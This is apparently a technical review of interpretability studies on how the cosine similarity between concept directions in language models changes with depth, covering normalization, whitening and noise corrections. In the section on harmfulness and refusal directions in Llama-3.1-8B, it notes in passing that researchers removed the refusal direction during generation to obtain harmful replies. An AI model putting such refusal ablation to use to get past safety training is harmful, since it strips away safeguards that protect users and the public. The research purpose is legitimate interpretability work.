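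The result fits the modest growth in GPT2-XL. At 4.5% growth per layer, the stream from 10 layers earlier is 64% as long as the current one, and the stream from 25 layers earlier is 33% as long. Norm growth therefore dilutes earlier outputs slowly, and a layer may still depend on information that takes up only a small part of the stream. The experiment did not measure whether the diluted outputs are the ones two concepts share, so it doesn't show that dilution separates concepts.

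### Cosines before and after normalization

The cosine similarity between two directions can differ between the raw residual stream and the normalized copy that a layer takes as input. The normalization before each attention block and MLP has its own gains, so the cosine can also differ between the attention and MLP inputs of the same layer.

The software that records the activations can change the result too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the mean subtraction, gain and shift can be moved into neighboring weights without changing the model's output. This is called folding, and interpretability software often does it automatically. The division by each token's scale has to remain because fixed weights can't perform it.

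Suppose a normalization layer has a gain of (3, 1). Without folding, the recorded output includes the gain, so the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. With folding, the next layer's weights contain the gain instead, and the recorded cosine is zero. The model produces the same text either way. A study that compares cosines after normalization therefore needs to report whether the gain is included and use the same convention at every layer.

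Cosine similarity computed after applying the normalization gain still ignores the weights that follow. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) note in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that cosine similarity captures only part of the similarity between tokens. It weights all dimensions equally, whereas an attention head compares tokens through its own learned matrices. Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can therefore still match strongly for a particular head.

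*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares raw and normalized activations in GPT-2 small, though for grammar rather than concept directions. It trains a matrix to transform word activations so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The best accuracy in recovering those links was 77.6% from raw activations and 77.4% from normalized ones. Normalization lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 percentage points across the model, and accuracy differed by more than 1.5 points only at the deepest positions, where norms grow sharply.

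The trained matrix can absorb the gain and mean subtraction, and the shift cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. The comparison therefore isolates the division by each token's scale, which apparently matters little for grammar in this model except near its end. The comparison does not measure how much the gain changes the cosine between two concepts.

To test how normalization changes the cosine similarity between concept directions, researchers would need to compute the directions at every layer from the raw activations, from activations scaled to equal length, and from activations after the gain. If the cosine fell only in the raw version, the concepts would not be more separate in the next layer's input. If it fell only after the gain, the gain would be causing the separation, and plots of the raw stream would not show it.

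### Models without LayerNorm

Another way to test the role of normalization is to remove it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed the LayerNorm layers from GPT-2 small by training it further on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer, Heimersheim and others later did the same with all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each token's scale with a constant, one normalization layer at a time, and trained the model between steps so it could adjust. They also added a training penalty for differences in scale between tokens.

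Removing LayerNorm raised the loss on OpenWebText only slightly. GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.505 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.480 for a control model with the same amount of extra training. For GPT-2 small, the figures were 3.080 and 3.013. On another dataset, the Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm failed badly on a few texts, which raised its average loss to 130, but its median loss stayed close to the original model's.

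Baroni and colleagues used these models to test common ways of tracing a component's influence. In GPT-2 small, they estimated how much each attention head directly affected the score of the correct next token. The usual estimate holds the normalization scale fixed, but removing a head changes that scale. The average error was about 49% of the true effect in the original model and zero without LayerNorm. Another method, attribution patching, uses derivatives to predict the result of replacing one activation with another. LayerNorm makes these derivatives vanish for changes along the stream's direction, so the researchers expected removing it to help, but accuracy did not improve. Other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause most of that error.

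Removing LayerNorm also changed how the models used length. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm at the first token grew from about 500 to 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it. The original model also has "confidence neurons", which add nearly the same amount to every possible next token's score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so these neurons must work by lengthening the stream, which makes the final normalization shrink everything else. Disabling them affected the original model but not the one without LayerNorm, which was also more confident on average. Growth in length can therefore serve to adjust confidence without separating any concepts.

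In these modified models, each layer applies the same linear transformation to every activation before reading it, so a concept direction of fixed length has the same effect on the layer's input however long the residual-stream vector is. Comparing the cosines between concept directions at each depth in a modified model and its control would show whether orthogonalisation depends on dividing by length. If the cosines fell equally in both models, dividing by length could not be what keeps the directions separate, though the modified model might still have learned the separation before LayerNorm was removed.

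### The causal inner product

A more basic problem is that cosine similarity depends on the choice of coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training on next-word prediction does not determine the angles between concepts at the model's output. As in Jiang and colleagues' model, the prediction depends only on dot products between text vectors, here called context vectors, and word vectors. Tripling the first coordinate of every word vector and dividing the first coordinate of every context vector by three preserves all these dot products, and therefore the predictions. But as with the gain of (3, 1), this change can give perpendicular word directions a cosine of 0.8.

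This freedom to change coordinates is greatest at the output. Within the stream, normalization layers divide by Euclidean length, so stretching the coordinates would generally change the model's behavior. Rotating the stream would leave the behavior unchanged if the normalization gains were first folded into the weights that follow them and the model's weights were then rotated to match. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work.

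One way to choose a geometry is to start with causally separable concepts, which are concepts that can vary independently. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French and male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because an English word cannot be changed into both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is a modified dot product that is zero for any two separable concepts.

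They estimate it from the covariance matrix Σ of the word vectors, which records how the coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. For word directions u and v, the product is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

This is the ordinary dot product after whitening, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also writes out. The formula assumes that, for a randomly chosen word, the values of any two separable concepts are unrelated. Even under that assumption, many other inner products satisfy the required conditions, and this one was chosen for simplicity.

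The same theory gives the context direction for a concept as Σ⁻¹ times its word direction, so the causal inner product of two context directions u and v is instead uᵀ Σ v. Suppose the word vectors have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. Two concepts with word directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) then have context directions (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0.8 between the word directions and −0.8 between the context directions, but the causal inner product is zero for both pairs. Concept directions from the residual stream correspond to context directions, but the correspondence is only approximate before the final layer.

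Park and colleagues tested the causal product on word directions for 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2 7B, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under both the causal and the ordinary product, but the causal product reduced the similarity between word frequency and many unrelated concepts and raised the similarity between English-to-French and French-to-German. In Gemma-2B, the causal product reflected the relations between concepts, but the ordinary product did not. A low ordinary cosine is therefore more informative in some models than in others.

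### Concepts in low-variance directions

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening with Σ helps transfer concepts between languages. They compared this whitening with a version that kept the same variances but assigned them to random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real version beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of cases and the random one in 51.0%. The specific directions in Σ therefore gave no detectable benefit for this task.

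They then examined where concept directions lie relative to the variation among word vectors. Their score is zero if a direction's squared length is distributed in proportion to the variance, and negative if more of it lies in low-variance directions. Concept directions from the final layer averaged −0.28, and the average was negative in all 17 models. Random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28, so comparing the two is more informative than the score alone. Concept directions were further into the low-variance region than matched random ones in 13 of the 17 models, all except two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

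Directions computed from the output word vectors had the opposite tendency in the four models where Acharya and colleagues compared them with random word pairs. Park and colleagues' theory roughly predicts this contrast, since multiplying a word direction by Σ⁻¹ enlarges its low-variance part. The two kinds of direction can represent the same concept but have very different cosines with the directions of other concepts.

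Low variance among word vectors does not imply low variance among activations. *From Stories to Features* found that activations varied more across tokens along concept vectors than along random directions. At the tenth block, the MLP counteracted variation along concept vectors about half as strongly as variation along random directions.

The activation variance along a direction is also a poor guide to the direction's effect. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that steering along the eight directions with the most activation variance changed the model's output by 0.12, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. Normalization may explain part of this, because the residual stream often varies most in length, and normalization removes changes in length. Guda likewise found in 18 models that the output direction for the predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the main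 directions of activation variance.

Acharya and colleagues also tracked their score across the layers. It averaged −0.01 at the embedding, −0.17 at the first layer, −0.30 halfway through and −0.28 at the end. Most of the move into low-variance directions happens in the first half of the model, so it is unlikely to explain a fall in cosine similarity that begins only in late layers, at least for the word-level concepts they studied.

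## Measured similarity between concept directions across depth

The clearest measured fall in cosine similarity is in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Chua and colleagues found that its directions for harmfulness and refusal are most similar near layer 12 and nearly perpendicular around layer 27. Similarity follows different patterns in other models and for other concepts, sometimes staying flat or rising with depth.

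### Harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B

Chua and colleagues compared a harmfulness direction, which represents the model's recognition that a request is harmful, with a refusal direction, which represents its tendency to decline. They computed each as the difference in mean activations between 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of dangerous instructions, and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a token of the chat template, the fixed text between the instruction and the reply. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaks near layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28.

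They computed a second pair of directions from the model's replies, averaging the residual stream over the first 32 tokens. To obtain harmful replies, they removed the refusal direction while the model wrote. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful replies minus the average for replies to harmless prompts, and the refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. The cosine between the two falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. Chua and colleagues describe the directions for different concepts as near-orthogonal at layer 27, but 0.27 corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees and is about 17 times the typical cosine between random directions in a model of this width.

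The two prompt directions come from the same prompts and differ only in the token position used. The falling curve therefore shows only that the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts has increasingly different directions at the two positions. Steering tests support the separate labels, but the difference in position could also explain the fall. Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token. After the last token of an instruction, the next token is part of the template whether or not the request is harmful. At the template token, the model is close to starting its reply, and a refusal usually starts differently from an answer. This difference in what comes next could be enough to separate the two directions.

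The reply directions avoid this problem because both use the same 32 tokens, but H appears in both with opposite signs, so a cosine of zero is not a neutral baseline. The cosine would be −0.5 if B, H and R were equally far from one another, and 1 if they lay on a straight line in that order. The fall from 0.45 to 0.27 means that the path through the three averages, from B to H to R, bends more sharply. This is harder to interpret than a separation between two independently measured concepts.

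A cleaner comparison would measure both concepts at the same token and vary them separately. The refusal direction could come from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The harmfulness direction could come from comparing harmful and harmless prompts that it answered. If the cosine between these directions also fell after layer 12, token position could not be the cause.

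### Same-concept pairs stay aligned

At layer 12, all four directions lie close to a single axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions are still aligned with each other, as are the two refusal directions, but directions for different concepts are less aligned than at layer 12. Position alone would not produce this pattern, because the template token lies between the instruction and the reply, yet the harmfulness direction from the instruction matches the one from the reply better than it matches the refusal direction from the template.

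The pattern also rules out uniform attenuation, in which noise or unrelated additions shrink every cosine by the same factor. Additions of unequal size fail too, as long as they are unrelated to one another and to the original directions. Suppose that such additions lengthen the four directions by factors g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄. Each cosine then shrinks by the factors for its two directions:

new cos(i, j) = old cos(i, j) / (gᵢ gⱼ)

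Let directions 1 and 2 be harmfulness and refusal from the prompt, and let 3 and 4 be the same concepts from the reply. After unrelated additions, the fractions of the cosines that remain multiply to 1/(g₁g₂g₃g₄) for the two same-concept pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 4), and also for the two different-concept pairs, (1, 2) and (3, 4). Unrelated additions therefore cannot lower the same-concept cosines much more than the different-concept cosines, or the reverse.

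In Llama, the cosine between the reply directions falls to 60% of its layer-12 value. If the cosine between the prompt directions fell to 20%, for example, the product of the two fractions would be 12%, and the same-concept cosines would have to shrink to about 35% of their earlier values on average. For same-concept directions to stay aligned while the concepts separate, the late layers must add components that a concept's directions share across positions and that the other concept lacks. Which cosines fall depends on the content of these additions, although the additions may well lengthen the directions too.

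### Raising the late cosine by fine-tuning

Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both directions together. At layers 25 to 28, they penalized the model whenever a harmful prompt's activation had a cosine below 0.5 with the harmfulness direction at the instruction token or with the refusal direction at the template token. For harmless prompts, they penalized any positive cosine. They applied the same penalties to replies and added two training terms, one for refusing harmful requests and one for keeping the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

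These penalties act on activations and do not directly reward a high cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions. As the activations changed, the researchers recomputed both directions every 200 steps and blended them with the old ones. After 4,000 steps, the cosine between the two directions had risen substantially in the trained layers, with a new peak at layer 27. It also stayed high in layers 29 to 31, which receive the trained layers' output, and hardly changed in the earlier layers.

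The low cosine in late layers is not a fixed consequence of depth, because the researchers reversed it by training 84 million added weights, about 1% of the model's own. The model kept its general abilities, averaging 0.668 across five benchmarks before the added training and 0.670 after. It refused 3.5% of safe prompts on one test, down from 10.9%, and 8.1% on another, up from 7.4%. A large separation between these two directions in late layers therefore seems unnecessary for most of what the model does. However, fine-tuning can change lengths as well as directions, so this experiment does not hold norm growth constant.

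### Three profiles in Qwen2.5-7B

Chua and colleagues repeated the measurements in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The cosine between the prompt directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with a slight bump in layers 13 to 19, and rises at the end. It does not peak near layer 12 and then fall. The cosine between the reply directions rises from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27, whereas it fell in Llama.

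The same-concept pairs also differ from those in Llama. At layer 12, the cosine between the prompt and reply directions is 0.19 for harmfulness and 0.10 for refusal. At layer 27, the values are 0.31 and 0.30. Each reply direction at layer 27 is closer to the other concept's reply direction, with a cosine of 0.69, than to its own concept's prompt direction.

Chua and colleagues report that the arrangement they found in Llama appears in five model families, including Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In all five, same-concept directions are positively aligned, and the reply directions for harmfulness and refusal are at least partly separate. But the comparison uses only one layer per model, which they chose with a score that favors low cosines between concepts and high cosines within them, so some of the separation at that layer comes from the selection. A single layer also cannot show whether similarity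 fell with depth.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, compared a different pair of concept directions in the same Qwen model and in its 3-billion-parameter version. Their safety direction is the difference between refusing and complying with 520 harmful prompts, and their reasoning direction is the difference between correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and science problems. They calculated the cosine separately at each layer, after whitening.

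| Layer | Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.471 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.138 | −0.015 |
| 10 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
| 20 | −0.092 | −0.305 |
| 26 | −0.164 | −0.747 |
| 30 | −0.231 | – |
| Last | −0.034 | −0.708 |

The early part of each profile clearly shows orthogonalisation. In the larger model, the cosine reaches zero by about layer 4 and then falls far below it, to −0.747, where the two directions are roughly opposite. Unrelated additions can only bring a cosine closer to zero, so this model's late layers must add opposing components to the two directions, which makes the concepts strongly related.

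The texts may explain part of that relation. Every refusal in the safety set is the same two sentences, so the safety direction includes whatever distinguishes that wording from the compliant replies. In the reasoning set, the correct solutions come from reference answers and the incorrect ones from the model, so the reasoning direction includes any difference in style between the two sources. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that using a single refusal template narrows what their safety direction represents.

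The whitening could also make the result depend on norm growth. Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance from 600 activations, too few to cover a space of 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions, so they added a constant of 0.001 to the variance in every direction at every layer. As activations get longer, the variance in the sampled directions grows but the constant does not, so directions outside the sample's span gain weight in the cosine.

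For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. If the sampled activations have a variance of 0.01 in the first coordinate and none in the second, the whitened cosine is 0.80. If every activation becomes ten times longer, the variance rises to 1 and the whitened cosine drops to −0.82. The ordinary cosine stays at 0.98 because the directions have not changed. It is unclear how much of the trend in the Qwen models comes from this effect, but making the constant proportional to each layer's variance would remove it.

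### Concepts that stay related

For many related concepts, the cosine similarity between directions does not fall with depth. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied six categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, a linear classifier learned to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences on similar topics, and its weights served as the concept direction.

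In OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, the average cosine between the six directions is 0.216 at layer 0, 0.274 at layer 6, 0.232 at layer 13 and 0.262 at layer 15. The early values are less certain because directions from resampled data agreed less well there, but the average is almost flat across the later layers, where the directions are more stable. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, has a similar range of 0.219 to 0.287 even though its activations are smaller, so the overall scale of the activations makes little difference to these cosines. The smaller activations do account for most of the model's greater sensitivity to added noise.

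Reblitz-Richardson checked whether any six classifiers would produce such a value by building a matched set for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The set used the same number of sentence pairs, the same kind of classifier and separate neutral counterparts for each concept. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.013 for the non-moral directions and 0.262 for the moral ones. The moral directions therefore share something that the method does not create. It may be emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences tend to be emotional.

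The moral directions acquired this similarity during training. Their average cosine in the later layers was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. Unrelated additions cannot explain the early rise, because they would have kept the cosine near zero.

Broader and narrower categories also stay related across layers. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 25 image models and 19 language models using pairs such as "mammal" and "dog". The average cosine between a parent concept and its child was about 0.72, and the two were positively related at every layer. The difference between the child and parent vectors was nearly perpendicular to the parent. At these average values, that difference is about 96% as long as the parent vector, so a child concept consists of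 its parent plus a new component of similar size. If later layers added more and more content specific to each child, the parent's share would shrink and the cosine would fall.

However, these concept vectors are averages of examples, with no contrasting set subtracted. They include features the examples share for reasons unrelated to the concept, and these features can keep the cosine high while the differences between concepts change. The vectors are therefore more informative about the stability of whole representations than about the stability of concept directions.

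The cosine similarity between whole activations from different prompts is just as stable across layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* measured it using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In all three models, activation norms and the distances between activations grew over the same layers where the cosines stayed flat, as they would if the layers only stretched the activations.

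In Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts become harder to tell apart with depth. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) drew a boundary around each concept's activations, using an average direction, a maximum angle from it and a range of norms. Their score is the fraction of activations inside the boundary that belong to the concept. With equal numbers of matching and non-matching examples, a score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

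The scores generally declined toward the later layers, most clearly for concepts defined by particular words. Tang and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that information about the current word fades with depth. But in several image models, separation increased sharply near the final layer. The score is not a cosine, and a single unusual example can widen a boundary, but its decline in the language models is in the opposite direction from orthogonalisation.

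The norm contributes little to these scores. Averaged over models and concept types, the score was 0.514 (barely above chance) with a range of norms alone, 0.578 with the angle alone, and 0.583 with both.

### Norm growth as a predictor

| Vectors compared | Source | Model | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness and refusal, prompts | Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | peak near layer 12, nearly perpendicular around layer 27 |
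| Harmfulness and refusal, replies | Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 to 0.27 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, prompts | Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | mostly 0.05 to 0.17, then a rise |
| Harmfulness and refusal, replies | Chua and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Reasoning and safety, whitened | Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.47 to −0.23, then back toward zero |
| Reasoning and safety, whitened | Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 to −0.75 |
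| Six moral concepts | Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-2 1B | roughly flat, 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Parent and child concepts | Shang and colleagues | 44 image and language models | positive at every layer, average 0.72 |
| Regions occupied by text concepts | Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | more overlap in later layers |
| Activations from different prompts | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | flat, about 0.2 |
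| Activations from different prompts | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* | Pythia-6.9B | flat, about 0.8 |

Norms grow with depth in nearly every model measured, but the cosine similarity between concept directions falls in only some of them. Norm growth alone therefore does not predict that concept directions will become more orthogonal. At most, it might contribute when some other condition holds, such as layers adding different vectors to each concept direction.

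Qwen2.5-7B is a stricter test because comparing concepts within one model removes differences in size, training and design. Between layers 12 and 26 or 27, the harmfulness–refusal cosine stays low in the prompts and rises in the replies, while the reasoning–safety cosine falls from −0.13 to about −0.75. A single norm curve cannot account for these three different profiles. The norms may grow at different rates because the activations come from different tokens and texts, but that would not explain why one cosine rises and another becomes strongly negative.

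Simple dilution also poorly matches the size of the fall in Llama. If the reply directions grew by 4.5% per layer, the rate for the whole stream in GPT2-XL, and all this growth came from unrelated additions, their cosine would fall from 0.45 to 0.12 over 15 layers. The measured cosine fell only to 0.27, which would require total growth of only about 1.3-fold from such additions. The directions might grow more slowly than the stream, or some of their growth might come from stretching or common additions.

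However, these comparisons don't clearly refute the norm-growth explanation. A model's stream could grow fivefold while the difference between its moral and neutral sentences stayed the same size, in which case the flat moral profile would be little evidence about concept directions that grow. OLMo-2 also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream, which tends to limit norm growth. If the growth in OLMo-2 were small, the norm-growth explanation would predict a flat profile there too.

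The choice of concepts affects how much a cosine can fall. Harmfulness and refusal are closely connected in a model trained to refuse harmful requests, so their directions start with a lot of overlap. The six non-moral concepts in OLMo-2 have an average cosine of 0.013 at layer 7, which leaves almost no room to fall toward zero. A representative set would need to include both pairs that start with high overlap and pairs that start with little, but published profiles tend to feature pairs that researchers already had reason to study.

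Absolute cosines from different studies are not comparable, because differences in method can change them by as much as the effects being measured. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.22 when they came from classifier weights and 0.41 when they came from differences of means. Six non-moral concepts that shared one set of neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.53, because all six directions included the contrast with those sentences. With separate neutral sentences, the average was 0.013.

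Trends within a study are safer to interpret than differences between studies, because the same method applies at every layer. A method's effect can still vary with depth, as it does with the fixed constant in Zhu and colleagues' whitening. Chua and colleagues' results for Llama and Qwen avoid most of these problems because they use the same texts, tokens and formula for both models. The reply cosine still moves in opposite directions in the two models. This is the best evidence in the table that the content of the updates matters more than the growth of the stream, though it comes from one pair of concepts in two models.

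### How a single concept's direction turns

Two concepts' directions can change across layers even when the cosine between them stays flat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tracked 17 concepts in 29 models (493 combinations). For each combination, it divided the network into stretches of layers around the peaks in separation between the concept's two sets of texts. The cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the main stretch averaged 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

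Noise in the estimates explains very little of this turning, since noise alone would leave a cosine of about 0.970. Much of the change can also happen between two neighboring layers. The largest turn between neighboring layers has an average cosine of 0.62, or about 52 degrees.

The direction becomes steadier at the end of a stretch but keeps changing. Its average cosine with the next layer's direction is 0.906, but this includes 493 cases in which the stretch ends at the last layer and the direction is compared with itself. In the other 598 cases the average is 0.828, which corresponds to a turn of 34 degrees in a single layer.

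This turning need not change the cosine between two concept directions, because a rotation of the whole space preserves the angle between them. If each direction turned in its own unrelated way, the cosine would shrink. A direction that has a cosine of 0.285 with its earlier version keeps 28.5% of its length along the old direction. If two directions both turn this far and their new parts are unrelated, the cosine between them is multiplied by 0.285², or about 0.08, so a cosine of 0.6 would fall to about 0.05.

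By this calculation, the average cosine between the moral directions in OLMo-2 would fall from 0.216 at layer 0 to about 0.02 if they turned by the typical amount and did so independently. The measured value at the last layer is 0.262, so these directions either turn much less than most or turn largely together and gain new components in common.

Shang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that concept directions rotate together across layers. They took the differences between one language model's representations of pairs of texts and, after equalizing the variance in every direction, looked for a single rotation that would match them to the same differences in another model. The match was good across a wide range of layers, especially middle and late ones, even when the two layers were at different depths. If many layers of one model match the same layer of another up to a rotation, they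 probably also match one another up to a rotation.

The same method could test orthogonalisation within a single model. Researchers could fit one rotation between two layers using half of the concepts, then apply it to the other half. A rotation preserves every cosine, so any fall in similarity among the remaining concepts would appear as error in the rotation's predictions.

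## Statistical controls for a falling cosine

Each concept direction is estimated from averages over a limited set of texts, so a different set would give a slightly different direction. This sampling error usually lowers the measured cosine between two related directions, so the cosine could fall with depth because the error grows relative to the concept signal. Unequal activation lengths, features common to all texts and a few high-variance directions can also affect the cosine. Researchers have controls for all these problems, but some controls can themselves produce or hide a fall.

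### How sampling noise lowers a cosine

Suppose two concepts have the true directions u and v, and a researcher measures u + e and v + f, where e and f are sampling errors that average to zero. If the errors are independent, the dot product is still u · v on average. However, the errors make both measured vectors longer, which lowers the cosine:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions. Reliability is the share of a direction's squared length that comes from the concept rather than from noise:

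R = S / (S + N), where N = V × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

S is the squared length of the true direction, and V is the variance among texts of the same class, summed over all dimensions. n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives a formula of this kind for differences of means and describes it as a vector form of a classical correction for noisy measurements.

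For example, let S be 16 and V be 400. With 200 texts per class, N = 400 × 2/200 = 4 and the reliability is 16/20 = 0.8. With 50 texts per class, N = 16 and the reliability is 0.5. If both concepts have the same reliability, a true cosine of 0.5 appears as 0.40 in the larger sample and 0.25 in the smaller one.

Uniform growth does not change reliability. If every activation triples in length, S rises to 144 and N to 36 in the larger sample, so the reliability is still 0.8. Noise can explain a fall only if the variation within each class grows faster than the difference between the classes. If V rose from 400 to 1,600 while S stayed at 16, the reliability would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, and the measured cosine would fall from 0.40 to 0.25 without any change in the true directions. Layers could cause this by adding a lot of variation between texts that is unrelated to either concept.

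Noise also makes concept directions look longer than they are, which matters when researchers check whether a direction grows along with the stream. Varshney simulated activations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 texts per class. When the true distance between the classes was 3.0 times the standard deviation in one dimension, the uncorrected estimate was 5.00, and when it was 0.5, the estimate was still 4.03. Subtracting the noise term N from the squared length reduced the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44. Without this correction, a concept direction can seem to grow with depth only because the activations around it have become more variable.

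### Noise from a shared baseline

The attenuation formula assumes independent errors, but many studies compare each concept with the same neutral texts. Any error in the neutral average then enters every concept direction with the same sign and makes the directions look more alike.

Suppose the true directions of two concepts are perpendicular, with S and V as before. With 200 texts in each set, the error in the shared baseline adds 400/200, or 2, to the dot product. Each measured direction has a squared length of 20, so the measured cosine is 2/20, or 0.10. With 50 texts in each set, the cosine is 8/32, or 0.25. If the directions were pure noise, the cosine would be about 0.5. When all the sets have the same size and variance, noise from a shared baseline therefore pulls the cosine toward 0.5 instead of zero.

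*Measured or Real?* (2026) describes the same problem for scores computed from a single training run, and gives an example in which no reliability correction can undo the bias. Using more neutral texts reduces the error but does not remove any real difference between those texts and both concepts. The error, the real difference, or both could have contributed to the average cosine of 0.53 among Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts when they shared one neutral set.

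Chua and colleagues' reply directions have the opposite problem. The average for harmful replies enters the two directions with opposite signs, so error in that average pulls their cosine toward −0.5. With sets of equal size and variance, noise could lower a true cosine of 0.45 to the 0.27 measured at layer 27 if the reliability there were about 0.81. With independent errors, the same drop would require a reliability of 0.60.

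### Split-half tests

To estimate reliability, researchers can split the texts for one concept into two random halves, compute a direction from each half and measure the cosine between them. Both directions represent the same concept, so without noise the cosine would be 1.

Each half has only half the texts and therefore twice the noise, so the split-half cosine r is lower than the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to repeated benchmark trials, corrects for this:

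R = 2r / (1 + r)

In the example with 200 texts per class, each half would have a noise term of 8, so the split-half cosine would be 16/24, or 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to the correct reliability of 0.8. Dividing the measured cosine of 0.40 by 0.8 gives the true value of 0.5, but dividing it by 0.67 would give 0.6. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) omits the Spearman–Brown step in a similar calculation for attention heads, and treats its adjusted correlations as a diagnostic rather than as estimates of the true values.

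Comparing different concepts across halves avoids this step. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the correction for two sets of noisy decisions. For concept directions, the correction takes the cosine between one concept's direction from the first half and the other concept's direction from the second half, then divides it by the typical split-half cosine. In the example, this is 0.33/0.67, or 0.5. If the researcher also splits the baseline texts, the two directions no longer share any baseline error.

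Neither correction works well when reliability is close to zero, because dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce almost any result. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* classifies an effect with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable, and does not treat a small correlation with it as evidence of no relationship. A near-zero cosine between concept directions needs the same caution, because if both directions had a reliability of 0.1, a true cosine of 0.5 would be measured as only 0.05.

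### How reliable concept directions are in practice

*From Stories to Features* tested the reliability of its 1,036 concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each vector is the average activation for 1,000 stories that express a concept minus the average for 1,000 stories that express its opposite. The researchers compared vectors computed from separate sets of stories:

| Stories for each side of the concept | Median cosine between independent vectors |
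|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.988 to 0.990 |
| 500 | 0.994 to 0.995 |

The reliability formula fits the first two rows well. If eight stories give a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, sixteen times as many should give 0.91 to 0.93. For 500 stories, the formula predicts only about 0.98. The measured value is higher, probably because the two larger samples kept each story with its matched opposite, which has the same characters and setting. Much of the variation between stories then cancels when the researchers subtract one average from the other.

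The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.997 for the full set of 1,000 stories, so noise barely affects these cosines. The researchers also compared each concept with its nearest neighbor, using separate halves of the stories so that shared noise could not make the two look more alike. In all three models, every concept was more than 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbor as noise alone would explain. Even warmth and empathy, which have a cosine of 0.943, have measurably different directions.

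Smaller studies need to check reliability directly, because a direction can classify texts well and still be unstable. Vectors from eight stories separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two such vectors had a cosine below 0.5 with each other. Reliability also varies by concept. Truthfulness versus lying and egoism versus altruism were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in every model, partly because the stories on the two sides used similar words.

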